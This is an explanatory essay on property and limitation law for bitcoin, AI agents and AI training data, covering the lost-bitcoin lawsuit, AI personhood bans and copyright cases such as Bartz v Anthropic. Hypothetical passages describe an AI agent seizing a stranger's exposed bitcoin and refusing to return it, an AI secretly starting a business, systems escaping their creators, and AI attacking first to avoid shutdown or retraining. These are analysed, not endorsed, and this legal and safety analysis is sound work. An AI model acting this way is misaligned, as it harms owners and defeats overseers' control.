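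Under the Limitation Act 1980, owners of goods can lose their title six years after an honest buyer acquires them from a thief. The rule depends on conversion, the wrong of dealing with someone else's goods as if they were your own. In *OBG v Allan* (2007), the House of Lords held that only physical things can be converted. Unless judges or Parliament change this, the time limit for claiming bitcoin could expire while the old owner still had title. English law avoids this outcome for land by extinguishing the old owner's title.

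American law deals with honest buyers much faster. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute that states can adopt, and since 2022 it has included an Article 12 on digital assets, which most states have now enacted. Under Article 12, people have control of an asset if they can:

- enjoy substantially all of its benefit,
- stop others from doing so,
- transfer control to someone else, and
- identify themselves as having these powers, for example by using a key.

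The second and third powers must be exclusive, but under the article a power counts as exclusive even if the holder shares it. Rosa therefore keeps legal control if she gives her husband a copy of the key.

A buyer who pays for the asset, obtains control in good faith and has no notice of anyone else's claim takes it free of that claim. If the employee sells Rosa's coins to such a buyer, the buyer owns them immediately, with no limitation period to wait out. In effect, Article 12 treats bitcoin like the merchants' notes that Robert Cooter discussed rather than like a stolen painting.

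The rule makes purchases secure without rewarding long possession. The employee never gains title, however long they keep the coins, and Rosa can sue for the value if she can identify the employee. If she can't, she bears the loss. This is harsh, but she was probably better placed to guard the key than the buyer was to investigate the coins' history. The rule does not protect buyers who can see that the coins are stolen.

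### Thirty-nine thousand silent addresses

Between 30 June and 10 July 2025, someone sent messages to about 39,400 bitcoin addresses that had been inactive for years. The sender claimed to have taken "constructive possession" of the coins and gave the owners until 10 October to respond. Galaxy Research, the research arm of a cryptocurrency firm, traced the funding for the messages to the same source that later paid for notices in a lawsuit (*‘Salmon Brothers’ Client Sues to Claim Legal Ownership of Satoshi’s Coins*, 2026).

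A plaintiff calling himself "Noah Doe" and two Wyoming companies filed that suit in New York in March 2026. It now covers 39,069 addresses, which in May held about 3.8 million bitcoin worth $293.5 billion. More than half of the addresses probably belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's unidentified inventor.

The plaintiffs rely on a New York lost-property statute, which lets a finder become the owner if nobody claims the property within a period that depends on its value. They do not claim adverse possession, which would be difficult because they have none of the keys. Doe says he found the addresses with an algorithm, and he gave the police USB drives that listed them, although anyone can look them up on the ledger.

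| Value | What the finder must do | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10 | Make a reasonable effort to find the owner | 1 year from the find |
| Under $100 | Deposit the property with the police | 3 months |
| $100 to $500 | The same | 6 months |
| $500 to $5,000 | The same | 1 year |
| $5,000 or more | The same | 3 years |

The median address holds 50 bitcoin, worth about $3.86 million in May. The plaintiffs' unnamed expert valued each address at under $10, reasoning that nobody may be able to recover the coins. For the median address, that valuation implies a chance of recovery below one in 386,000. But Galaxy Research found that the owners of 339 addresses, about one in 116 of those that received the messages, moved coins before the suit began. On a realistic valuation, the three-year wait would apply, so even the first batch of addresses, which Doe took to the police in January 2025, would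 not qualify until 2028.

A more basic objection is that people who do nothing with their coins have not necessarily lost or abandoned them. Baker McKenzie's *The Lost Bitcoin Litigation* (2026) notes that abandoning property normally requires intending to give up ownership, and that many people hold bitcoin for years as an investment. The plaintiffs left 424 addresses off the list because they showed activity, but coins have since moved from several that remained. The list also includes 79,957 bitcoin that a hacker stole from the Mt. Gox exchange. Another address on it has no key, because its designers meant to make the coins there unspendable.

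English squatters on registered land can also benefit from an owner's silence, but only after ten years of possession, and the registry writes to an address that the owner supplied for the purpose. Doe, by contrast, has possessed nothing, and most bitcoin software doesn't display messages like his. Much of it hides the tiny payments that carry them because spammers use the same method. Owners who see the message must also come forward as holders of a fortune to defend the case. Doe asked to sue under a pseudonym because known holders risk kidnapping.

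The judge allowed the plaintiffs to notify the defendants of the lawsuit by the same method, which they did in May. The case might have gone unopposed, but Ian Cohen, a lawyer with no stake in it, asked to file a brief against the claim. On 5 June the judge paused the proceedings until 14 July to consider his request. As of mid-November the ownership claims were unresolved, so the 2025 notices had not yet given anyone title.

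Winning would not give the plaintiffs the keys, so they couldn't move the coins. But Galaxy Research warns that whenever an owner deposited some of the coins at an exchange, the plaintiffs could show the exchange the judgment and try to have those coins frozen. The lost-property theory would then burden owners who had never lost control of their coins. It is a much weaker case for title than adverse possession, in which the claimant has at least used the land.

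### An AI agent with a wallet

Suppose a company, Tern, runs an AI agent (a program that pursues goals with little supervision) that sells translations. The agent has the key to a bitcoin wallet and rents servers from a cloud provider. In 2027 it finds a key that a stranger, Hana, accidentally posted online, and moves her ten bitcoin into its wallet. Tern dissolves in 2029, but nobody switches off the agent, which still earns enough to pay for its servers. By 2047 it has held Hana's coins for twenty years.

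Adverse possession does not ordinarily apply to bitcoin, but suppose a court used the English rules for unregistered land, with their twelve-year period.

| Element | Hana's coins | The servers |
|---|---|---|
| Actual possession | The agent can spend the coins | The provider has the machines in its own building |
| Open | Anyone can see where the coins are, but not who controls them | The provider knows it has a customer |
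| Exclusive | Yes, unless someone else has a copy of the key | No, the provider can switch the machines off |
| Continuous | Until the agent spends the coins | Only while the agent stays on the same machines |
| Without permission | Yes | No, the agent pays rent |
| Intention to possess | The agent acts like an owner, but it is not a legal person | The agent only uses the machines under a contract |

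The claim to the servers fails because a paying customer has permission to use them. The first difficulty with the claim to the coins is who would be making it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that wherever the law has ruled on the matter, it classes AI systems as objects. An object cannot possess anything for itself, so until 2029 the possessor was probably Tern, which held the coins through its agent much as a farmer possesses a field through a farmhand. Tern may not have known about Hana's coins, but someone who means to control whatever is in a place can possess things there without knowing about them, such as a letter on the doormat.

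After 2029 the coins may have no possessor. Under English rules the wallet would pass to the Crown, which would know nothing about it. If no legal person was controlling the coins, a court could treat Tern's possession as abandoned after two years, and the time already counted toward title would be lost.

The agent's lack of a human mind might not matter much. English courts infer an intention to possess from what squatters do, and an agent that refuses every request to return the coins behaves like a determined squatter. The main obstacle is that courts have no legal person to attribute this behaviour to. Even if legislators made the agent a legal person, its records might show that it was holding everything for Tern, which would defeat a claim on its own behalf.

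If the agent runs in six places and every copy has the key, a court would also have to decide whether there is one possessor or six. This hardly matters while Tern exists, because all the copies act for Tern.

Hana can see that her coins have gone but not who has them, which puts her in the Cassirers' position rather than Pye's. Courts in New York and England have let victims of cryptocurrency theft sue unnamed defendants and notify them through the blockchain. Alexander and colleagues illustrate an older method of suing over a thing whose owner is unknown with an American case from 1828, *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*. The judgment binds everyone with an interest in the thing. But while a court can order an official to seize casks of wine, it cannot seize bitcoin without the key or the help of someone who holds the key.

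Hana's silence should count against her only once she had a practical way to recover the coins. The cloud provider could have stopped the agent at any time in those twenty years, but it had no reason to know about Hana. Tern had much more reason to act, because it built a system that could take a stranger's money and then left it running. That is a reason to make Tern's managers pay, but not to give anyone title to what the agent took.

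The agent had Tern's permission to hold the money that Tern put in the wallet, so time did not run while the company existed. An agent that outlives its company is in a similar position to the Grahams after their licence ended, except that the Grahams were people and Pye could have sued them.

### The personhood bans

Some American states have barred judges from solving these problems by treating an AI system as a person. According to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), Idaho was the first, in 2022, and Utah the second, in 2024. The sponsor of Idaho's statute had warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves, and the statute denies personhood to animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects as well as AI.

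AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists Idaho, Utah, North Dakota and Tennessee as states that ban AI personhood. Including North Dakota seems to be a mistake. According to Liebman, legislators there removed the ban before passing the bill and enacted only a general definition of "person".

The bans have little immediate effect because AI systems already had no legal rights, but they mainly stop judges from creating any. Since an owner must be a legal person, a court in these states could not award title to an AI possessor, no matter how long it had held the property.

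Ohio's House Bill 469 is more specific about property and would declare that AI systems cannot own, control or hold title to anything, including digital assets. Everything an AI system generates or manages would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". The bill would also make the owner or user responsible for harm that the system causes, so the person who profits would usually carry the risk. The bill had not passed as of September 2026, and it will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the session ends this month.

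Assigning everything to a responsible person is sensible when such a person exists. But one company may develop a system, another deploy it and a third operate it, and the bill doesn't rank them. A literal reading might even give Hana's coins to Tern, because Tern's agent was managing them. A court would presumably read the bill as choosing only between AI systems and the people behind them, without changing outsiders' rights. It is also unclear who would own an agent's holdings under the bill if its developer is anonymous or its company has dissolved.

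A company could also provide a way around the narrower bans. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explains that American corporations need human directors, but that limited liability companies have looser rules. The founder of such a company could sign an agreement requiring it to do whatever a program decides, then resign as its only member. The uniform act on these companies lets one exist without members for 90 days, and the founder's agreement could arguably extend this. New York allows 180 days, or another period set in the agreement.

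AI Frontiers notes that the bans do not address whether a non-person may run a corporation. A company is a legal person and can already gain land by adverse possession. An AI system running one could therefore have contractors fence a vacant lot, then wait for the limitation period to end. The company would hold the title, even if no human had decided to take the land. Ohio's bill would partly close this route by barring AI systems from serving as directors or managers.

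Rothenberg (2016) argues in *Can Siri 10.0 Buy Your Home?* that courts could let an advanced AI hold real estate in its own name, as a corporation does, while earning money for shareholders under human oversight. He thinks only Congress should let an AI own property as a human being does.

These laws determine who can hold legal title, but they don't resolve the moral question. Some researchers think AI systems might be conscious or become so. If they are right, an AI could have interests that deserve weight even if the state doesn't let it own anything. Having interests would not by itself entitle the AI to Hana's money.

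### Fagan's prize for capture

The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that when one AI agent creates another without human instruction, nobody owns the new one. Fagan thinks this would be a mistake, mainly because ownerless systems would escape tax and could undercut competitors that pay it. He proposes assigning every autonomous system to someone.

In his view, if people can trace a system to its creator, the creator owns it and whatever it produces. He bases this on accession, the principle that gives a calf to the owner of the cow. In his example, a company called Parent builds an AI to find gaps between existing patents. The AI secretly sets up a business that sells medical software based on its discoveries. He would give the whole business to Parent, because Parent would invest less in such systems if it could lose what they earned.

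He would give an untraceable system on a firm's private server to the firm, since it probably started there, and one in the cloud to the first person who gains decrypted access to it. The cloud company gets no priority, because it has no more reason than anyone else to put the system to good use. Governments or charities could offer a bounty when capturing a system would cost more than the system is worth, and also for systems that commit fraud or hack computers.

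Under this rule, title comes from taking control, and the length of possession hardly matters. Someone who captures an AI gains title to it at once, while an AI gains no title to a wallet even after holding it for twenty years. Time counts only against the person who lost the system. Fagan compares the lost system to a captured wild animal that escapes, which remains its captor's property for a short while and then becomes available to anyone.

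First possession works well for a fox, because only one hunter can have it. He argues that decrypted access is equally easy to verify, since a person either controls the code or doesn't. But two people can decrypt separate copies of the same system, and both would control the code. Possessing a copy would also do little to stop the original. The rule would work better if it rewarded control of the wallet and shut down the other copies, but the captor would then have to hold every copy of the key, which is difficult to prove.

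The rule also depends on creators giving little thought to the risk of loss. Suppose a system would be worth 100 and costs 91 to build. A creator who sees a 10 per cent chance of losing it expects only 90 and does not build it. Fagan assumes that accidental losses are so unexpected that creators ignore them. If so, letting finders keep the system discourages nobody from building one. That assumption seems optimistic once rivals can legally keep whatever escapes, because some might help a system to escape or remove the marks that connect it to its creator. American law currently forbids much of this, since breaking into a computer is a crime, and Fagan accepts that legislators would have to change the law to permit capture.

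Even then, capturing the agent should not give the captor good title to Hana's coins. Like the chimney sweeper's boy who found the jewel, the captor might have a better claim than later hackers, but Hana, who may be easy to trace even if the agent is not, would still have the older and better title.

### Trading with AI systems

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to let some AI systems own property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they consider a future in which powerful AI systems have goals that conflict with human goals. If the law treats such a system as a mere object, its developers can switch it off or retrain it at any time, and it can't keep anything it earns, so it has little to lose by attacking first. Humans who understand this have more reason to shut it down early, which gives the system still more reason to act. Salib and Goldstein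 argue that both sides could be stuck in this position even though both would prefer peace.

Their remedy is a set of basic private rights: to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. These would let humans and AI systems trade, and both would have something to gain from keeping the peace. In a simple version of the argument, an AI system gains *b* each year from trade, values the future at a yearly discount rate *r*, and could seize resources worth *a* in a single attack. Leaving aside the risk that the attack fails, it does better by trading if

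*b*/*r* > *a*.

If trade is worth 5 a year to the system and the discount rate is 5 per cent, peace is worth 100, more than an attack worth 60. If the system cannot own anything, trade is worth close to zero to it and the attack looks better. Property would also give courts something to take away. AI Frontiers points out that companies respond to fines without being conscious, and suggests that a judge might punish a lawbreaking AI by cutting off its access to computing power.

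The main objection is that rights to own property and control companies could help an AI system gain great wealth or political power at everyone else's expense. This could undermine the bargain, because a richer system would depend less on trade with humans and an attack would be more likely to succeed. If *a* rose from 60 to 150 in the example, peace worth 100 would no longer be enough. Copying makes the problem worse, since one company could create an enormous number of artificial owners.

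AI Frontiers rightly replies that a sufficiently powerful system might accumulate wealth without legal status, but lawful wealth is easier to build up and harder to challenge because banks and courts help protect it. Limiting what AI systems may own would reduce the danger, but it would also give them less to lose. Nobody yet knows whether such systems would respond to these incentives as the argument requires.

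The case for trade does not require letting AI systems acquire property by adverse possession. A system that can own land could in principle acquire it this way, and might be unusually good at it. It could search the records for neglected lots, maintain thousands of them at once and never miss a deadline. But Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have a stake in keeping agreements, and adverse possession gives title to someone who holds property without the owner's agreement. A legislature could let AI systems buy property but not acquire it by adverse possession, much as Brazil reserves its urban rule for residents.

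## AI developers' use of copyrighted works

AI developers train models on many books, articles and song lyrics, often without asking the copyright owners. In the United States, doing this for many years does not by itself create a right to continue. An owner who waits can lose the chance to sue over old copying but can usually still sue over new copying.

Copyright is the exclusive right to copy, distribute and adapt a work. Copying a novel doesn't stop its author from using it, whereas taking someone's bitcoin deprives the owner of it. The closest comparison in land law is a right of way gained by long use, but copyright law doesn't let anyone gain a right to copy a work through years of copying it. Copyright generally expires seventy years after the author's death, and then anyone may copy the work.

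### Each copy starts its own three years

Under the US Copyright Act, an owner must sue within three years after the claim accrues (when the right to sue arises). Justice Ginsburg (2014) explained the separate-accrual rule in *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer, Inc.*, under which each infringing copy creates a new claim with its own three-year limit.

Paula Petrella owned the copyright in her late father's 1963 screenplay about the boxer Jake LaMotta, and said that the film *Raging Bull* was based on it. She renewed the copyright in 1991, complained to the studio, MGM, in 1998 and sued in January 2009, seeking relief only for copying since January 2006. The lower courts dismissed the whole suit for laches (unreasonable delay), but the Supreme Court let it proceed. Because of her delay, MGM kept its earlier profits, but it did not gain a free right to use the screenplay in future.

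Ginsburg had accepted a laches argument against the Oneidas nine years earlier. The cases differ because laches traditionally applies where the legislature has set no deadline for suing, and Congress had set one for copyright. She also saw nothing wrong with owners waiting to see whether an infringement does any harm, because otherwise they would have to rush to court over trivial ones.

MGM's complaint had some merit, since Petrella admitted she had waited to sue because the film was in debt. Justice Breyer and two colleagues dissented, and the Federalist Society notes his worry that an owner could delay until evidence for the defence was gone. The majority answered that an owner who deliberately misleads an infringer about suing can lose the whole claim through estoppel, though silence alone is not enough.

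The three years may also start later than the copying. Many appeals courts apply a discovery rule like New Jersey's for stolen art, so time runs only once the owner knew or should have known about the infringement. In the US Supreme Court's *Warner Chappell Music, Inc. v. Nealy* (2024), Sherman Nealy sued over alleged infringements going back ten years, involving music that his former business partner had licensed while Nealy was in prison. The Court held that an owner with a timely claim can recover damages no matter how old the infringement is. It assumed, without deciding, that the discovery rule applied. Appeals courts disagree on that issue, according to Faegre Drinker (2024), and three dissenting justices thought the Copyright Act almost certainly has no such rule.

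### A novel copied in 2021, 2022 and 2026

Suppose a developer, Kestrel, downloads Mira's novel from a pirate site in March 2021. In May 2022 it copies the file again to train a model, and in February 2026 it makes another copy to train a successor. Mira sues on 1 December 2026.

| Kestrel's copying | Deadline if time runs from the copying | Deadline if Mira could first have known in June 2025 | Deadline if she could have known in January 2023 |
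|---|---|---|---|
| Download, March 2021 | March 2024, too late | June 2028, in time | January 2026, too late |
| Training, May 2022 | May 2025, too late | June 2028, in time | January 2026, too late |
| New training, February 2026 | February 2029, in time | At least February 2029, in time | At least February 2029, in time |

The 2026 claim survives on every version, although Kestrel may defeat it by showing that the copying was lawful. The older claims survive only if the discovery rule applies and Mira could not reasonably have learned of the copying sooner. She has a good argument on that point, since developers rarely publish full lists of their training data and Kestrel's copying was much less open than the Grahams' grazing.

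If the older claims have expired, Kestrel may be able to keep running the 2022 model. This depends on whether the model contains a copy of the novel. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. A week later, a Munich court held that language models that had memorised song lyrics did contain copies of them. If the 2022 model contains no copy and does not reproduce passages from the novel, running it may involve no new infringement, in which case Mira could not stop it. Kestrel would then have something close in practice to a right gained by time. But developers replace their models often, and training a replacement usually means copying the works again.

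### Losing the copyright itself

American appeals courts generally hold that a claim to own a copyright accrues only once, when one side plainly denies the other's ownership and the other side knows or should know about it. If the person whose ownership was denied does not sue within three years, they can no longer claim to own the work. They also can't sue over new copies when the real dispute is about ownership, because they would first have to prove that the copyright was theirs.

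Jimmy Merchant and Herman Santiago, two members of Frankie Lymon and the Teenagers, sued in 1987, saying that they had co-written the group's 1956 hit "Why Do Fools Fall in Love". A jury agreed, but in *Merchant v. Levy* (1996) the federal appeals court in New York held that they had waited too long to sue, so other people kept the rights to the song.

The rule resembles adverse possession because an open challenge to the owner's title starts the clock, and an owner who doesn't sue in time can lose the claim permanently. It is fairer than the rule under which Pye lost its fields, because an owner whose title is clearly denied knows there is something to sue about. But three years is a short time in which to sue over a right that can last more than a century.

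An author who does nothing for three years after someone else openly claims to own the author's work can lose the right to contest that claim. This rule does little to help AI developers, because a developer that calls its copying lawful denies owing the author anything, but not that the author owns the book. The rule could matter to people whom developers pay to write training examples, if a developer openly claims to own that writing and the writers don't contest the claim in time.

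### What Anthropic paid for

In August 2024, Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company had downloaded books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis in June 2021 and Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. Copyright claims must be brought within three years of accruing, and the first download was older than that when they sued, so claims over it may have needed the discovery rule.

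In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use, an exception that lets people copy a work without permission for some purposes. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the work's market. Alsup did not extend this ruling to the more than seven million pirated books that Anthropic had saved in a "central library", some of which it might never use for training.

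The parties settled before the trial over the pirated copies. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* put the range of possible damages at $200 to $150,000 per infringed work. The maximum for the roughly 482,000 books in the settlement would have been about $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book before fees. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and the first payments should go out in the week of 23 November, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

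In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading, scanning, keeping and use of the listed books, including for training. The release does not cover conduct after 25 August 2025 or claims about the models' output, and according to the notice it is not a licence. Anthropic must also destroy the downloaded files, unless the law requires it to keep them. It told the court that neither pirate dataset had been in the training data of any of its commercially released models, so the settlement did not require it to withdraw a model.

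Some owners did lose their claims in the Anthropic settlement by staying silent. Anyone who neither opted out nor filed a claim could lose the right to sue and receive nothing, unless a co-owner of the book acted. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that owners had claimed about 91 per cent of the books, which leaves some 43,000 unclaimed. The settlement resembles the English system for registered land more than a limitation period, because owners' silence counted against them only after a court-approved effort to notify them. Some owners opted out, and their separate lawsuits were continuing in July, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

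### The rulings since *Bartz*

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in San Francisco, Vince Chhabria, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. He thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be unlawful, because models could flood the market with competing works. Meta still won, because the plaintiffs had not produced evidence of this. The law professor Contreras (2026) attributes the outcome to "poor lawyering".

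On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on AI training. It held that the developer Ross Intelligence had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters' editors write for the legal database Westlaw. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, stresses that Ross had used them to build a competitor to Westlaw. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court specified that this was not a generative AI case, so it is uncertain how far the reasoning applies to chatbots.

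A larger case is pending in New York, where *The New York Times* and other publishers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over 10.8 million works. The US government supports the developers' fair-use defence. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the Wikimedia Foundation thinks training was probably fair use but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. The judge had not ruled by early November.

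On 21 October, a judge in California hearing music publishers' claims against Anthropic seemed open to the company's fair-use defence. Nine days later she called its arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on 4 November a judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to amend them.

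The parties in these cases mainly dispute what the developers copied, how they got it and what they used it for. The length of time a developer has been copying books does not in itself strengthen its fair-use defence.

### Where can a right to continue come from?

| Source | Past copying | Future copying | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Covered only if the licence says so | Allowed within its terms | The owner who granted it |
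| Settlement like *Bartz* | Claims released | Not allowed unless the settlement includes a licence | Owners who did not opt out |
| Fair-use ruling | Lawful, so the developer owes nothing | Probably lawful if the facts are similar | The parties, though other courts may follow it |
| Delay | Claims expire one by one | No right to continue | Each owner separately |

A fair-use ruling is most valuable to a developer because it allows use without the owner's consent and may persuade other judges. Anthropic's deputy general counsel said after the settlement that Alsup's ruling "remains the law today", but a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, so a licence is more reliable, though narrower.

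Anthropic paid about $3,000 per book in the settlement, but this did not give it permission to copy those books again. If it trains on them in future, it must still rely on fair use or obtain a licence.

### Would a court destroy a widely used model?

If a court finds that training infringed copyright, it can order the destruction of infringing copies and of equipment used to make them. In its 2023 complaint, *The New York Times* asked for the destruction of OpenAI models that incorporate its articles. The Federal Trade Commission obtained a similar remedy in a 2021 settlement that required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built with its users' photos.

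Reliance matters much more at this stage than in deciding who owns the copyright. Ginsburg pointed to *Chirco v. Crosswinds Communities* (2007), in which a developer allegedly copied an architect's design for a housing project. The copyright owners knew about the plans before construction but sued only after the builders had finished more than 168 homes, 109 of them occupied. The appeals court let the owners seek money but refused to consider ordering demolition, which would have forced innocent families out.

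AI companies can argue that destroying a model would similarly harm millions of users who did nothing wrong, and that any one book contributed very little to the model. Ross made a version of this argument in March 2026, when it told the Third Circuit that the government "heavily relies on AI models", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). Ross was arguing for fair use and lost, but the argument would have a better chance against a request to destroy a model, because judges must consider the public interest and the hardship to each side before granting an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something).

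Copyright owners can answer that the developers knew the risk. In *Petrella*, Ginsburg told the lower court to examine MGM's claimed reliance closely, considering how early MGM knew about the claim and whether it could have sought a court ruling. Developers have faced lawsuits over generative AI since 2022 and have kept investing. Also, unlike the owners in *Chirco*, who watched the project being built, many authors had no way to know that a developer had copied their books.

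The comparison with homes is also weak because a family can't easily replace a house, while most users can switch to another model, and developers regularly retire old models themselves. A court could therefore give a developer a year to replace an infringing model, charge it a royalty in the meantime, and order it to delete the copied files immediately. That would protect users without letting the developer keep the infringing model indefinitely. For a large general-purpose model, courts seem likely to award money and limit what the model can reproduce rather than order its immediate destruction.

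The main objection to awarding only money is that developers can take first and pay later, at a price a court sets. In *Petrella*, the government suggested that the court could let MGM keep using the film if it paid a reasonable royalty. This is a liability rule like the one Merrill proposed for knowing trespassers. It works well when a developer would otherwise have to bargain with hundreds of thousands of owners, some of them untraceable. But if the royalty is no higher than an ordinary licence fee, a developer has little reason to ask permission first.

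The *Bartz* payment shows how hard it is to choose the right amount. If training is fair use, $3,000 per book is a heavy penalty for piracy, because Anthropic could have bought and scanned many of the books for perhaps $20 each. The payment may be too low if training requires a licence, since HarperCollins arranged a deal in 2024 in which an AI company would reportedly pay $5,000 per book for three years of training rights, with half going to the author.
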